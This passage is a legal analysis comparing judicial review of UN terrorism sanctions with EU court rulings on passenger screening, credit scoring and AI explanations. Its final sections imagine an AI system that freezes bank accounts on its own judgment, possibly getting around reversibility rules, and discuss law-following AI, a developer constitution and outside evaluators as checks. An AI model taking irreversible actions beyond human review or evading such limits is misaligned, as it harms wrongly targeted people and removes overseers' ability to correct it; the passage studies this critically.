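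A British judge could declare section 13 incompatible with the European Convention, but the section and the freeze would stay in force. The person could then complain to Strasbourg, where Britain would have to show that its courts can check a listing for arbitrariness, as the Al-Dulimi judgment requires. Britain is better placed to do this than Switzerland was because, as a permanent member of the Council, it sits on every sanctions committee and sees the information that members share there. The Foreign Secretary could put that material before a judge in closed session, whereas the European Commission had only a summary of the case against Kadi. The High Court could therefore test a listing on better evidence than the judges in Luxembourg had, though it still could not lift the freeze.

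## Judgments made by software: what courts have required since 2022

A government proposed each name on the 1267 list. Governments also use software to look for suspects whom nobody has named, and the Security Council has made part of that work compulsory. It unanimously adopted *Resolution 2396 (2017)* under Chapter VII on 21 December 2017, when fighters who had joined ISIL were returning home from Syria and Iraq. Paragraphs 11 and 12 require states to make airlines hand over passengers' identity details and to develop the means of analysing passenger name records, the information recorded about a booking. Paragraph 13 requires states to keep watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists, and paragraph 15 requires them to collect biometric data such as fingerprints.

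Some of this screening serves the older sanctions, since the identity details are supposed to show when someone on the 1267 list tries to fly. The American delegate also expected the data to identify "known and previously unknown" terrorists, according to the record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017). A list of names cannot reveal an unknown terrorist, so an authority has to infer from how a person books and travels that he may be one. Each state draws that inference by its own methods, without a committee in New York or an Ombudsperson to question it.

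The resolution leaves courts plenty of room because all four paragraphs tie the state's duty to domestic law, international law or human rights. A judge therefore does not need the presumption that the European Court of Human Rights used in Al-Dulimi's case. But the paragraphs on borders contain no procedure for a traveller whom a computer has wrongly flagged, which leaves that to national and European law.

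### Five false alarms in six

The European Union already had a directive on passenger name records, dating from April 2016, through which its members can meet the duty in paragraph 12. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian statute implementing the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the directive was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

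Under the directive, airlines send the records of every passenger flying into or out of the Union to a national passenger information unit. Software there compares the records with databases and with criteria the unit has set in advance, such as patterns in how people prepare a journey. If it finds a match, an official must review the case individually before the unit may pass anything to the police. The CJEU noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that at least five out of every six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false alarms (paragraph 106).

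Despite that error rate, the judges did not consider the system unsuitable, because it had already found some passengers who posed a risk. But they held in paragraph 124 that its suitability depended essentially on the human check. The unit may pass on a name only if the official finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. The police must prefer the official's result to the computer's where the two differ, and they may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone. Officials who reject five flags in six are evidently not approving whatever the computer produces, but the figure does not show how many of the people whose flags they upheld had done anything wrong.

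The CJEU also confined the comparison to databases on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The directive referred to "relevant" databases, which could have included the files of intelligence services or private companies. The limit does little for a person whom the 1267 Committee has listed by mistake, because the software will match his name correctly and an official who checks the match will find an apparently good reason for it.

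The ruling is best known for excluding self-learning systems. In paragraph 194 the judges relied on the directive's word "pre-determined". Criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them or their weights without human intervention or review. In paragraph 195 the judges added a reason that did not depend on the directive's wording. Because artificial intelligence is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. The official could not then review the match properly, and the passenger might lose his right to an effective judicial remedy, particularly if he wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

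These two reasons do not cover the same systems. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze cannot alter its own criteria, so it arguably passes the test in paragraph 194, even though nobody may be able to explain its matches. A simple scoring rule that recalculates its weights every night fails that test, although anyone could follow the arithmetic. The scope of the prohibition is debatable, according to a 2023 analysis in Verfassungsblog, an online forum for constitutional lawyers. The second reason matters more for judicial review, and it implies that a frozen but inexplicable system should be excluded as well.

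While the authorities are handling his case, a passenger must learn enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue, but he does not have to see the criteria themselves. Once he sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where State security is at stake. The judges took this from *ZZ*, the 2013 ruling that also lay behind the rules on closed evidence in Kadi's second appeal.

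The Court of Justice could have annulled the directive, but upheld it on these conditions by reading it narrowly, much as the European Court of Human Rights had read the resolution that ordered the confiscation of Al-Dulimi's money.

### When a score is the decision

In passenger screening, an official reviews the computer's result before it takes effect, but in consumer credit that review may be only a formality. SCHUFA, a German company, sells its customers scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that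 its customers made the decisions. A German data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden judges were concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

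In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision, provided that it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They readily accepted that the score had a sufficient effect on OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

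The ruling depends mostly on that finding. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description when they decided whether a score could be a decision. If a lender could show that its staff often overruled SCHUFA, the score might no longer count as a decision. This is reasonable where staff actually weigh each application, but it gives lenders a reason to add an employee who confirms nearly everything. A court would struggle to detect this from the lender's written procedures. It would need to know how often the employee disagrees with the score, the kind of figure the European Commission had collected for passenger screening.

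SCHUFA also argued that a judge hearing an appeal from a data protection authority should check only whether the authority handled the complaint as required. The CJEU disagreed and required full judicial review. The General Court had rejected a similarly limited role for judges when it ruled for Kadi in 2010.

OQ had not sued for a loan and did not get one. The German judges still had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception for scoring, as the law firm Heuking noted in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

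### An explanation that can be checked

In Austria a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The firm claimed trade secrecy and told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 a federal administrative court held that the firm owed her a meaningful account of the logic involved, or at least sufficient reasons for withholding one. CK sued again after the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce that judgment, decided that the firm had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

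The Vienna court that heard CK's second case suspected that the firm had given her false information. According to the firm, her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down. A court-appointed expert thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the firm would also have had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

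The Court of Justice took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it had produced. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in language that lets CK understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must meet this requirement even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

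An explanation of that kind helps someone decide what to contest, but it may be inaccurate, and CK had reason to doubt hers. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, but they held that the firm must explain any difference between the result it told her and the one it had actually used. If the firm claims that some of the material is a trade secret, it must give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much CK may see. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the formula even if CK cannot. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling came more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour.

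Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. A person has this right if an organisation used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. But the organisation may know as little about the system as OQ's lender knew about her score.

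Article 86 is also not yet of much use. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month. A lawyer could argue that Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties, has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date to assume.

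### How the software rulings compare with the sanctions cases

| | UN sanctions | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the decider | The authority that adopts the implementing measure, even if it copies the Committee's list | The company that produces the score, if the score largely settles the outcome |
| What reasons the person receives | Individual, specific and concrete grounds for suspicion | An intelligible account of the method and of which data it used |
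| Who sees the evidence | The judge, and the person unless secrecy is justified | The same, with a court or data protection authority deciding on trade secrets |
| What happens if a reviewer objects | A court can annul the European freeze, but the UN listing stays; for the Ombudsperson, reverse consensus applies | A passenger's file goes no further; a refusal of credit stands until someone changes it |

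The two cases differ most on who counts as the decision-maker. In Kadi's case in 2008, the Court of Justice reviewed the EU regulation that copied the 1267 Committee's list. In OQ's case, it held that the company that produced her credit score had made a decision, even though a lender had formally refused her. The same approach in Kadi's case would have pointed to the Committee, over which no court has jurisdiction.

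The facts partly explain the difference, because a bank may lend to someone with a bad score, whereas the Community had no such freedom over the names on the list. But in both cases the judges settled on a decision-maker within their own jurisdiction who could be ordered to explain or correct something. This approach is practical, though it works only where such a decision-maker exists.

Dun & Bradstreet had to explain its method to CK, whereas the Commission had to tell Kadi why he was under suspicion but not how the Committee had reached its view. The difference makes sense because a score often has no reasons apart from the method that produced it. A government that accuses a man of paying a terrorist can state the payment and the date, but a program may have flagged him because a hundred small features of his bookings resembled those of other people, none of which would look suspicious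 by itself.

The two lines of cases agree most closely on evidence. In both, a party that relies on secret material cannot keep it from the court merely by calling it secret. Judges can reasonably demand more disclosure of trade secrets than of intelligence, because a company that shows a judge its formula risks losing business to a competitor, while an intelligence service may be risking a source's life.

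The outcome that applies during a dispute matters most to the person concerned. An official who doubts a passenger match stops it at once, without having to convince anyone, which is a stronger position than the Ombudsperson's. CK and OQ, like Kadi, remained subject to the original outcome while they challenged it. A right to an explanation changes this only if the refusal also lapses when no adequate explanation is given, and the Court of Justice did not require that in CK's or OQ's case.

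### A judgment that enforces itself

The comparison is weakest for an AI system that carries out its own judgments. None of these rulings concerned such a system, so what follows is inference. A company or a group of governments could use an AI system to find people who finance terrorism, and give it direct control over accounts at banks in forty countries. If the system concluded that a trader was financing terrorism, it could block all his accounts within seconds.

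Kadi could win in Luxembourg because a European regulation had frozen his assets. In the imagined case, no state has adopted any measure about the trader, so a court may have nothing to annul.

A system that can block accounts itself does not need officials to cooperate, so nobody has a chance to hesitate before it acts. The Security Council depended on governments to carry out its decisions. Swiss officials were therefore able to suspend the confiscation of Al-Dulimi's money while he applied to the UN, and African governments were able to threaten in 1998 to stop applying the sanctions on Libya.

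The SCHUFA ruling offers a partial answer. A European court can treat an automated result as a decision and hold the company that produced it responsible. If the operator has staff, money or servers within a court's reach, the lack of a regulation may not matter much. Banks are also subject to national law, so a judge could order a bank to reopen the trader's account. This answer fails if the operator has immunity, as the UN does, is based in a country whose courts will not act, or cannot make the system undo what it has done.

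Speed is the harder problem. Kadi waited years for a favourable judgment, but his money was still in the bank. If a system had transferred the money, destroyed a company's records or shut down a power station, no later ruling could restore the earlier position. Courts can grant interim relief in urgent cases, but only if somebody knows what is about to happen, and the trader would learn of the judgment against him only when his card stopped working. Libya did know in 1992, and the Council still adopted resolution 748 before the International Court of Justice had ruled on its request.

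A designer could delay the effect of the system's judgment until a reviewer had time to object. The drawback is that a person warned of a freeze could move his money, as the Court of Justice accepted in 2008. A better rule might allow the system to impose only brief, reversible measures, which would lapse unless a reviewer independent of the operator confirmed them. The default would favour the person, as it does in passenger screening. But such a rule protects nobody if the system can get around it, and a court that examines the matter afterwards cannot prevent that.

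### Proposals for constraining AI systems in advance

This is partly why some proposals build limits into the system itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person instructing them wants them to. They think the law should require this at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Theirs is an academic proposal and binds nobody unless a legislature adopts it.

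Instructing a software agent to follow the law does not settle which authority prevails when two conflict, as the sanctions cases suggest. Suppose the Commission had not relisted Kadi in November 2008, and a bank had used such an agent to manage his account. A European judgment would have freed the money, while a UN resolution still required every state to freeze it. The agent would need a rule about whose reading of the law to accept, and governments have not agreed on one.

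In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it tries to give its Claude models through training. Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate, using criteria that include whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved act openly. Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic asks for it.

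By these criteria, the Committee that listed Kadi in 2001 would have had a good claim to authority, since it acted under a treaty that almost every state had accepted, but a poor record on accountability and openness. Reasonable people, or a model, could weigh those points differently. The constitution may influence what Claude does, but it has no legal force over anyone else. Anthropic can amend it, and a person the model had misjudged could not rely on it the way CK relied on the GDPR.

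In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting third-party evaluators who would work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary, so the evaluators can bind the companies only as far as the companies agree, and neither pledge gives a court or a regulator a role.

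Evaluators are in a position like Kimberly Prost's in 2010, when she could report to the Committee but not recommend removing a name from the sanctions list. She gained more power a year later, through reverse consensus. An evaluator would have something like it if a company could not release or keep running a system over the evaluator's objection without giving reasons to someone it did not control.
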